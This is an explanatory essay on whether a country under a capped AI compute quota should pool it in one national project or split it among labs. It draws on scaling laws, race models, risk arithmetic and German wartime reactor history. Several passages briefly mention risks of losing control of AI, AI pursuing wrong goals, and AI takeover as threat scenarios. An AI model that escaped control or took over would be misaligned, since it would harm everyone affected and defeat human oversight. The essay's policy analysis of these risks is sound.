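# One national AI project or several labs: how to use a capped national compute quota

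## The choice a national compute cap creates

"Compute" is the computing power, supplied by specialized chips, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. People measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). A training run is the long calculation that produces a model, and its size is the total number of FLOP it takes. Frontier labs are the companies and institutes that train models near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

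Many researchers, some legislators and several lab executives want to limit how fast frontier AI advances, and many of their proposals would do this by limiting compute. If a law or treaty went as far as capping the total AI compute a country may use, the country would have to decide who gets this national quota. It could create a national project, meaning a single organization, owned or directed by the state, that holds all or nearly all of the country's quota for frontier AI. Or it could split the quota among labs that each decide how to use their share. No country appears to have such a quota in force, so the evidence comes mostly from proposals, models and older programs that faced something similar.

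### Why limits on AI fix on compute

Chips are easier to track than ideas that leak or skilled people who change jobs, because chips sit in buildings and draw a lot of power. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, so other countries can probably see a large project and interfere with it. They add that this could change. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI.

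A more general argument comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios and policy proposals. Its paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues that anything that really slows AI development must either cut an input, such as training compute, compute for experiments, or human or automated labor, or impose a safeguard that makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. Another of the group's papers, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), argues that inspectors have to know what a lab's chips are doing even when a rule doesn't mention chips. For example, if a rule forbade a lab to use its newest model for research, a lab that wanted to cheat would do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

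Larsen and Dean describe how a company could account for its compute. It would log every job on its chips and the hours each took, then convert different chip types into one unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100. It would then sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In their sample disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. The sorting is the weakest step because, as they admit, they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. A quota on "frontier" compute alone would have the same problem, but a quota on all AI compute would not, because inspectors would only have to count the total.

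Compute is only a proxy for the AI capabilities people worry about. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed quota can yield more capable models every year.

### A quota, a per-run limit and a capability ceiling

The term "capping AI" covers more than one policy, and the case for a single national project depends heavily on which cap a country is under.

A national quota limits the total compute all the labs can use, which creates a tradeoff between one project and several. Labs that pool their quota under one management can train a larger model than any of them could alone, but they give up having independent teams.

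A per-run limit caps the compute used in any single training run, whoever conducts it. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten labs may each train a model with that much compute, but merging would not allow them to train a bigger one. The merged lab might finish sooner or run more experiments along the way, but it would not gain the main benefit of pooling, which is the ability to do a larger training run. A per-run limit also doesn't cap the national total, since every lab can keep buying chips.

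A capability ceiling forbids developers to build, or to use in certain ways, any model above a stated level of ability, regardless of how much compute went into it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that governments measure ability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and ideally add private tests that developers can't prepare for. They would apply the ceiling to use, letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, with nine months as their best guess. Under such a rule, a national project would be allowed to do no more than a small lab. The remaining argument for a single project is mostly that one developer is easier to inspect than six.

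Some of the most concrete proposals of 2026 fit none of these descriptions, because they limit the share of its own compute that each company may use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean suggest 15%. Lifland and colleagues sketch a tighter rule, under which at least 70% of a company's compute would serve outside users and at least 25% would go to safety research, with nearly all of that research's code and results published. That leaves at most 5% for everything else. These rules are not quotas, because a company that doubles its chips doubles its permitted research. A merger doesn't change the permitted total, since the same percentage applies to each company before and after, but the merged company could put all of it into one run.

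If a government combined a quota with a strict per-run limit, labs would again be unable to train a bigger model by pooling their compute. A complete halt, which Barnett and Scher eventually want, would leave no frontier quota to divide. The choice between one project and several therefore arises when a country may still do frontier work, but less of it than its labs would like.

### From one project to an open split

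"One project or several" sounds like a choice between two things. There are at least six, here in rough order from the most centralized to the least:

1. One state-owned project. The government nationalizes the labs, which means taking ownership of them, or builds its own, and everyone else stops frontier training.
2. A merger, forced or voluntary. The labs' staff, chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) go into one organization, which may stay in private hands.
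3. Closing every lab but the leader. This spares the country the trouble of joining rival teams together, but what the closed labs knew scatters unless the leader hires their people.
4. One shared training program with many sellers. A single body trains the frontier model, and companies run it and build competing products on it.
5. Several labs under common rules. Each lab keeps its own management and its own part of the quota, and all of them accept the same safety requirements and inspections.
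6. An open split. Labs receive their parts of the quota and do as they like within ordinary law.

A single project with a legal monopoly on frontier training could still include several companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a tentative design for a coalition of democracies that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Forethought expects such a project, compared with regulated private companies, to reduce racing and leave more time for dealing with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but also to lead to more concentration and abuse of power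 and less innovation. The design doesn't assume a compute cap, and Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

Barnett and Scher rated two arrangements near the ends of the range. They give a US national project that races for control of AI worldwide a low risk of misuse by terrorists and the like, but a high risk of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI. They rate misuse and loss of control as high risks under today's light regulation of private labs, and war and authoritarian rule as medium risks. By these ratings, centralizing lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risks of war and authoritarian rule, and the risk of losing control stays high.

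The ratings are the authors' judgment, and they describe a project that is racing. A project under an internationally agreed quota would have less reason to race, provided it trusted the other side's count of its compute, so the ratings for war and loss of control may not apply. The rating for authoritarian rule probably still does, because that danger comes from power concentration, meaning control of advanced AI by so few people that others can no longer check them. Giving the whole quota to one project does nothing to reduce that danger.

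### What changes when the total is fixed

Without a cap, somebody who wants to start a lab raises money and buys or rents chips. Chips may be scarce for a while and prices may climb, but manufacturers make more, and no existing lab has to shrink.

Once a quota is full, a new lab can get chip-hours only if another user gets fewer. Money alone is no longer enough for a lab to enter the field. Somebody has to allocate the quota, and in doing so decides which labs may compete.

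It is hard to think of a neutral way to divide the quota among several labs. Allocating it according to the compute each lab holds when the cap begins would protect incumbents and shut out labs founded later. An auction would favor the richest bidder. Judging labs on their results or safety record would give officials a great deal of power over the companies and give the companies a strong reason to lobby them. If the law let labs trade quota, one rich lab might buy the others' quota, leaving the country with a single project even though nobody had decided to create one.

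A cap would also change race dynamics, the pressure on a developer to cut precautions because a rival may finish first. Labs that split a quota can't get ahead by buying more compute, so they would compete on algorithms, talent and their claim to the next allocation. Whether this eases the pressure depends a lot on what the allocator rewards. If quota goes to whoever has the best model, the pressure could easily get worse.

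Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared a limit on AI progress to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The comparison works fairly well between countries but fails within one. A government owns all of its missiles, whereas private companies own or lease most frontier compute in the United States. A compute cap, unlike a missile treaty, therefore raises the question of which competing firms get to use the quota.

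### Where limits stand in December 2026

The current round of proposals gained momentum with an open letter in July 2026. Employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. The signatories argued that this research could soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

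The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter was published. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, later put the number at over 1,300. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The letter does not mention a quota or how a country should divide one.

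Under IFP's reading of "pacing", the government would name the kinds of automated research that could do severe harm, set thresholds for them, and encourage any company that crossed one to move compute and staff to safety work or to serving customers. Lifland and colleagues published their options for domestic limits in August, and Larsen and Dean followed in November. They estimate that their 15% rule, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI) by about a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. For the longer term, the AI Futures Project proposes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which several companies keep working under a verified international limit.

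Amodei asked for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, and ranked an international "speed limit" on self-improving AI among the hardest agreements to reach. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable. On November 30, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He now proposes a waiting period, which would require a company to hold a new frontier model for 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's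 'Pacing 2.0'*. A waiting period restricts when a lab may use a model but doesn't limit how many chips the lab may own.

The nearest thing to a national ceiling is a bill in the US Congress, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would immediately freeze AI data centers across the country until strong national safeguards exist (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The House version covers new construction and the expansion of existing sites (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

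A freeze on data center construction is a cruder limit than a quota, because owners can still increase compute by putting newer chips in old buildings. It would also leave the country's compute with whoever already controls a data center, without anyone deciding that they should have it. IFP gives the proposed ban as an example of a possibly "draconian" measure that would slow AI research and also deny the country new compute for solving other problems. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the House bill had nine Democratic co-sponsors in June and was unlikely to pass.

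MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go much further. MIRI accepts that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that the world would forgo some useful capabilities, and that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian control, though MIRI believes the present course opens more.

None of these proposals has become a national cap on compute. Labs can still buy as much as they can afford and suppliers can deliver. Anthropic, whose chief executive is asking for slower progress, signed $517 billion of compute deals in eleven months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

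## What pooling gains and what it loses, in numbers

Suppose a country has a yearly compute quota of C for frontier AI. It can give all of C to one national project, or C/5 to each of five labs. Real labs are less equal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, the five labs were using 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone and ten times as much as SpaceXAI alone, so a factor of five is a reasonable middle case. Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) puts the gain from consolidating US compute at four to five times the largest project.

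### The bigger training run

Developers begin training a language model by having it predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They call this stage pretraining, and the "loss" measures how bad the predictions are. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to the results:

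L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget a bigger model must be trained on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in proportion, and that labs had been making their models much too big. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it easily beat Gopher. Their rule for balancing model size and data is known as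 the Chinchilla scaling law.

If a lab balances N and D optimally, its reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The 2022 fit had α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, so αβ/(α+β) is 0.155. A lab with C/5 therefore has 28% more reducible loss than the pooled project (5^0.155 = 1.28).

That fit was faulty because DeepMind's fitting software stopped before it reached the best values, as the original team confirmed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula for Epoch AI. They got α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which raises the penalty to 33%. The old fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new one implies about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

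A third more reducible loss is only a small increase in total loss, because most of the total is the floor. If C is 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what Gopher used, then on Epoch's fit the pooled project would train a model of about 72 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 1.97. Each of the five labs would train a model of about 32 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and reach 2.03. The gap is under 3% of the total loss. It would be narrower at today's budgets, though the formula is less reliable there because nobody fitted it to runs near that size.

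*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original guidance on balancing model size and data. But Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors when a model is very large or very small for its data, because it treats the effects of size and data as separate. They raise the sum of the two reducible terms to a power k, which lets the effects interact. With their fitted values, cutting compute to a fifth raises the reducible loss by 12% on one set of training runs and 18% on another, compared with 23% and 30% under the old formula. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the new formula puts the minimum loss lower and so treats more of the loss as reducible.

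Training on 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so it may not be best if the quota also covers serving users. Developers now deliberately train smaller models for much longer because small models take less compute to run. They also do a great deal of training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that in 2025 OpenAI made a better model with less training compute by concentrating on that later stage. Pretraining loss is therefore a poor guide to what a lab would gain from five times the compute.

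### Converting compute into time

A more useful measure is the time a lab with C/5 would take to reach the pooled project's current level. If better algorithms and data make training r times as efficient every year, the lab needs ln 5 / ln r years to make up the factor of five. The pooled project keeps improving in the meantime, so the lab stays that many years behind.

For some years the usual value of r was about 3. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a higher best guess of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

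| Yearly gain in efficiency | How far a lab with C/5 trails |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 2.3 years |
| 3× (older estimate) | 1.5 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 8 months |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 5 months |

At 10× a year, and with the labs' actual shares instead of equal ones, OpenAI would be six or seven months behind a merger of all five labs, and SpaceXAI would be a year behind it.

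These estimates are very uncertain. Ho warns that they rest on few data points and could change "depending on the day". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that models at a fixed training budget improved by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3× to 60× a year. The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute anyone has needed to match an earlier model's capability. At that rate the lag would be under five months, but the figure probably doesn't apply here. Developers who are catching up can copy the leader or train on its outputs. If a country splits its quota equally, its labs have no pooled project to copy, though they might be able to copy a foreign one.

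A cap could also slow r down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that help more at larger scale, while training compute was growing about fourfold a year. In its experiments the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, a fixed quota would remove part of what has driven progress, and small labs would gain less from each new idea than a big project would. The lag would then be longer than eight months. But the evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extends its conclusions to 10²³.

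In practice, developers with less compute have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Those developers can imitate the leaders, so four months is probably too optimistic for five labs with nobody ahead of them.

If the country accepted a cap to slow AI down, reaching each level eight months later is hardly a loss. But if a rival country has the same quota and pools it, the lag could matter a great deal.

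### Where a per-run limit removes the gain

All of this assumes the pooled project is allowed to put its extra compute into one run. If the law also sets a per-run limit that each of the five labs can already reach, the lag from run size falls to zero. If the limit is twice what each lab can reach, the project's largest run can be only two times the size of a lab's instead of five, and at 10× a year the lag shrinks from eight months to under four.

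A country under a strict per-run limit would have to justify pooling on other grounds, such as safety or the cost of experiments.

### Experiments that five labs each pay for

Final training runs use a small share of a lab's compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released.

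Serving users takes another large part of a lab's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, and the split was roughly even in 2025. For Anthropic in 2025, it estimates $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving.

Let C be 100 units, of which 50 serve users, 45 go to experiments and related research, and 5 go to final runs. Each of the five labs then has 10 units for users, 9 for experiments and related research, and 1 for final runs. Now suppose that a quarter of each lab's experimental compute goes to experiments that the other four labs also do. Together the labs use 11.25 units on these experiments, but doing them once would take only 2.25. Pooling would free 9 units, nearly twice what all five labs together use for final runs. If the overlap were half, it would free 18.

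On these assumptions, ending duplication could matter more than combining the final runs. A project that moved the 9 units into training would have 14 units for training, compared with 1 for each separate lab. But nobody seems to have measured the overlap, and the figure of a quarter is only an illustration. The shares are also measured by spending. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, experiments would use a smaller share of a quota counted in FLOP than of one counted in chip-hours.

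Some of the duplication is useful, because a second lab that repeats an experiment may catch a mistake. Labs also already avoid some duplication by learning from one another. If they learn a lot this way, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and put more of their research compute into final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't. A government could get much of the saving without a merger by making labs share their results, but labs that can't buy more compute would have a stronger reason to keep good ideas to themselves.

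### Five teams in a race

Pooling might also make developers more careful. In the best-known model of this, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters.

Each of n teams has a capability c, the speed it could reach without precautions, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which slows it by the same amount. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Capability usually decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners on safety when μ is small. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the others. It doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster if e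 = 1. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving it a reason to overtake. If instead no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

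The chance of disaster then works out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | μ = 1, nobody knows | μ = 1, everybody knows | μ = 4, nobody knows | μ = 4, everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 0% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 0% | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |

These figures are useful for the direction of each effect, not as forecasts, because μ and e have no measured values. More teams and more enmity raise the risk, and both do the most harm when cutting corners matters more than skill. The paper also reports a surprising result, that information raises the risk. Even when each team knows only its own capability, the risk is higher than when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

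Under the model, splitting the quota equally brings the labs closer together, which shrinks Δ and leaves the leader less room for safety. A country that followed the model would rather give one lab a clear lead. It would also worry about audited compute disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose, because they would show each lab how close its rivals were.

Later research casts doubt on both conclusions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people in a simplified race could choose a safe or an unsafe way to advance, those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe one. A big lead might therefore make the other labs more reckless, although players in a game have much less to lose than a lab does. On information, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg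 and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This model seems closer to the situation under a cap, where labs would watch one another for years. The same paper cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, directly relevant to a quota, that more of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed when it is divided among more firms.

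The largest gap in the Armstrong model is that it assumes a single team poses no risk. With no rival, the team has no reason to give up any safety, so it chooses s = 1. A real national project could be careless or incompetent even without competition, and it would probably have foreign competition. Five domestic labs and one foreign project make six teams, for which the risk is 72% if μ = 1, e = 0.5 and every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Merging the five labs leaves two teams and a risk of 42%. But if the merger turned a commercial rivalry into a national one and raised e to 1, the risk would be 67%, and most of the benefit would be lost. The model also includes no regulator and no way for competition to make labs safer.

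### Drawing from the urn

A simpler argument for pooling is that fewer attempts to build a powerful AI mean fewer chances of disaster, even if the labs aren't racing. If each project has an independent 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 5% with one project and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five.

The total risk depends heavily on how independent the labs' risks are. Labs use similar designs, data and safety methods, and they hire from one another, so they may share flaws. If all their risk came from a shared flaw, either every project would fail or none would, and five projects would be as dangerous as one. If about half of each lab's 5% risk came from a shared flaw, the chance that at least one of five labs fails would be about 14%.

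The five labs would also train smaller models than the pooled project, and smaller models may be less dangerous. For the five projects together to be no riskier than one project with a 5% risk, each would need a risk of about 1%. That is conceivable if danger rises steeply with capability. But the labs would reach the pooled project's level some months later, and each would then carry the same 5% risk unless somebody had used the extra time to make AI safer.

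The number of organizations may also be the wrong thing to count. A national project that trains five different models in a year may be taking the risk five times. Pooling lowers the risk only if the project builds fewer dangerous systems than five separate labs would, or checks each one better.

Labs also differ in how careful they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose four labs each have a 1% risk and the fifth has 21%, keeping the average at 5%. The total risk is about 24%, and taking away the fifth lab's quota cuts it to 4%. If a government can identify the reckless lab, it can remove most of the danger without merging the other four. Otherwise, it might put that lab's managers in charge of the national project.

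The urn argument leaves out the benefits a project might produce, including safety research and AI systems that help defend against dangerous ones. It also assumes that one bad draw is enough to cause a catastrophe and that nobody could contain it.

### Five approaches to the same problem

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for splitting in 1961, writing about parallel research and development. Early in a difficult project, nobody knows which design will work best, and estimates of cost and performance are often badly wrong. Trying several designs at that stage usually costs little compared with finishing one, so Nelson argued that it can be worth starting several, learning from them, and choosing later.

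Statistics gives a rough estimate of the benefit of trying several approaches. If the quality of independent approaches follows a normal distribution, the best of two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54, so each extra approach adds less than the one before.

Suppose approaches differ in how efficiently they use compute, and the logarithm of efficiency follows a normal distribution. A pooled project that settles on an average approach has five times the compute of each of five small labs. The best of the five labs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so it matches the pooled project only if one standard deviation corresponds to about a factor of four in efficiency (four to the power 1.16 is about five). If efficiency improves 10× a year, a factor of four is about seven months of progress. Labs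 do differ in the quality of their algorithms and data, as Ho notes, but it is unclear whether they differ by that much. Under a binding per-run limit, the pooled project can't use its extra compute in a single run, so even small differences between approaches favor having several labs.

Five labs may not take independent approaches, though, because they may all read the same papers and copy one another's successes. If the quality of their approaches has a correlation of 0.75, the best approach's advantage over the mean falls by half, to 0.58 standard deviations. This similarity therefore weakens Nelson's argument for splitting the quota, as well as the urn argument against it.

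Nelson's argument is also about the number of approaches, which need not match the number of owners. A national project could run five internal teams, use a fifth of its quota on their trials and give the remaining four-fifths to the best one. At 10× a year, the trials would delay it by only about five weeks compared with putting everything into one approach from the start, and it could expect to pick a better approach. Separate labs can't do this, because a lab that loses has no reason to hand its compute to the winner. However, an idea that does badly in a small trial may be the best one at full scale, as the transformer results suggest. The project's managers would also have to keep giving compute to approaches they don't believe in, whereas a rival company with its own quota could pursue those approaches without their permission.

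Combining five research staffs also doesn't produce five times the research. In a July 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well people can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. The 1.16 figure doesn't account for this management work. It also counts a failed approach only as wasted money, whereas the urn argument is about approaches that fail catastrophically.

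## Nuclear precedents: rival German groups and the American weapons laboratories

Governments running nuclear programs in the 1940s and 1950s had to decide whether to give a scarce technical input to one team or several. None of these programs worked under a legal cap, but wartime Germany was in a similar position because it had very little of a material its reactors needed.

### Two German groups, one small stock of heavy water

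Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, which splits easily when a neutron hits it. Each split releases two or three fast neutrons, which uranium-238 tends to absorb. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split another atom of uranium-235, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Very pure graphite works, and so does heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen.

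Physicists use k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, to measure how close a reactor is to working. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k reaches 1. A small reactor loses too many neutrons through its surface, so no arrangement works below a minimum size.

Germany's program was divided from the start. In April 1939, scientists alerted both the education ministry and the army to nuclear fission, and each started a project (Reed, 2020, *Piles of piles*). The army soon pushed the ministry's project aside, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, and put its own expert, Kurt Diebner, in charge. The institute's staff wanted the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg, who got the job in 1942. Diebner moved to an army site at Gottow, outside Berlin. Both men went on building experimental reactors, competing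 for the same uranium metal and heavy water.

Walther Gerlach, a Munich physicist, had full control over the money for nuclear physics from January 1944. He had the power to stop the two German groups from working separately, but he let them carry on that way until very near the end of the war.

The rivalry did produce a better design. Heisenberg preferred to stack plates of uranium between layers of heavy water, whereas Diebner spread small cubes of uranium through it. In late 1943 a Gottow reactor with 240 cubes multiplied neutrons better than any earlier German one. Heisenberg's group built two more plate reactors in 1944 anyway. It switched to cubes only for its last experiment, B-VIII (or B8), which it assembled in early 1945 in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in southwest Germany. The team hung 664 cubes, each 5 cm on a side, in about 1.5 tons of heavy water. B-VIII came closer to sustaining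 a chain reaction than any other German reactor, but it never did so.

Koeth and Hiebert (2019), in *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube*, argued that the two German groups would have had more than enough uranium cubes for a working reactor if they had pooled them. While tracing a cube from Haigerloch, they found American documents describing about 400 more that had belonged to Diebner's group. An earlier computer model had suggested that the B-VIII reactor might have worked with 50% more cubes, or roughly 1,000, and the two groups together had about 1,060.

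Later calculations undercut this case for pooling. Park (2022), in *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor*, tested the idea directly with a simulation that follows neutrons through the actual arrangement of cubes. Park puts Diebner's share at 470 cubes.

| Arrangement | Cubes | Heavy water | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-VIII as built | 664 | 1,304 liters | 0.958 |
| Diebner's cubes added to the same tank | 1,134 | What still fits in the tank | 0.951 |
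| Best layout with the heavy water on hand | 1,134 | 1,500 liters | 0.968 |
| Smallest version that works | 1,134 | 2,509 liters | 1.001 |

Adding Diebner's cubes to the B-VIII tank would have made the reactor slightly worse. Its cubes were already too close together for neutrons to slow down properly between them, and more cubes would have left even less room.

*Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, by Park, Zhao and colleagues including Koeth and Hiebert, later raised the requirement to about 1,500 cubes and 3,390 liters of heavy water. Germany had made enough uranium metal for 2,374 cubes, but over the whole war it obtained only about 2,643 liters of heavy water of the purity used at Haigerloch. B-VIII held 1,400 liters, or 41% of what it needed. With the entire wartime supply, Heisenberg would have reached 78%. Even that figure overstates what was available, because an explosion at Leipzig in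 1942 destroyed some of the stock, and *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that contact with air was diluting the rest.

A German team reached much the same conclusion with different software. *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945* (Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 430 uranium cubes could have been enough, given 3,162 liters of completely pure heavy water. By that calculation, Heisenberg already had more uranium than he needed without Diebner's.

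The one dissenting paper, *Heisenberg's reactor equation and his last reactor project B8* (2025), uses diffusion theory, a simpler mathematical approximation, and finds that B-VIII was very close to working. If that were right, a modest amount of extra material might have been enough. But the simulations model the cubes and their surroundings in much more detail, and recent ones by separate groups put k at about 0.94 to 0.96, so they probably deserve more weight.

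Merging the groups would therefore have brought Germany closer to a working reactor, but probably would not have produced one. Even with a reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb, because its scientists had apparently done little research on extracting plutonium from used fuel.

A more serious weakness was that both groups ended up depending on the same moderator. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist at Heidelberg, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that it was unsuitable. The program turned to heavy water from Norway. Park, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Early Reactor Programs*, think that Allied bombing and sabotage of the Norwegian plant made the difference between failure and success.

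Reed treats Bothe's result as an experimental error. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) argues instead that Bothe was right about the graphite Germany could make, because American manufacturers started with much purer petroleum coke. According to *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, the best German industrial graphite absorbed more than twice as many neutrons as the purified graphite in the first American reactor. In either case, having rival groups did not give Germany a second route to a reactor. The groups competed over how to arrange the uranium, and both were stuck when heavy water ran short.

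### One organization, several routes to a bomb

The Manhattan Project, the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs, had a single commander from September 1942, General Leslie Groves, but it pursued two methods of making bomb material. One was to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is difficult because the two are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. The other was to run a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically.

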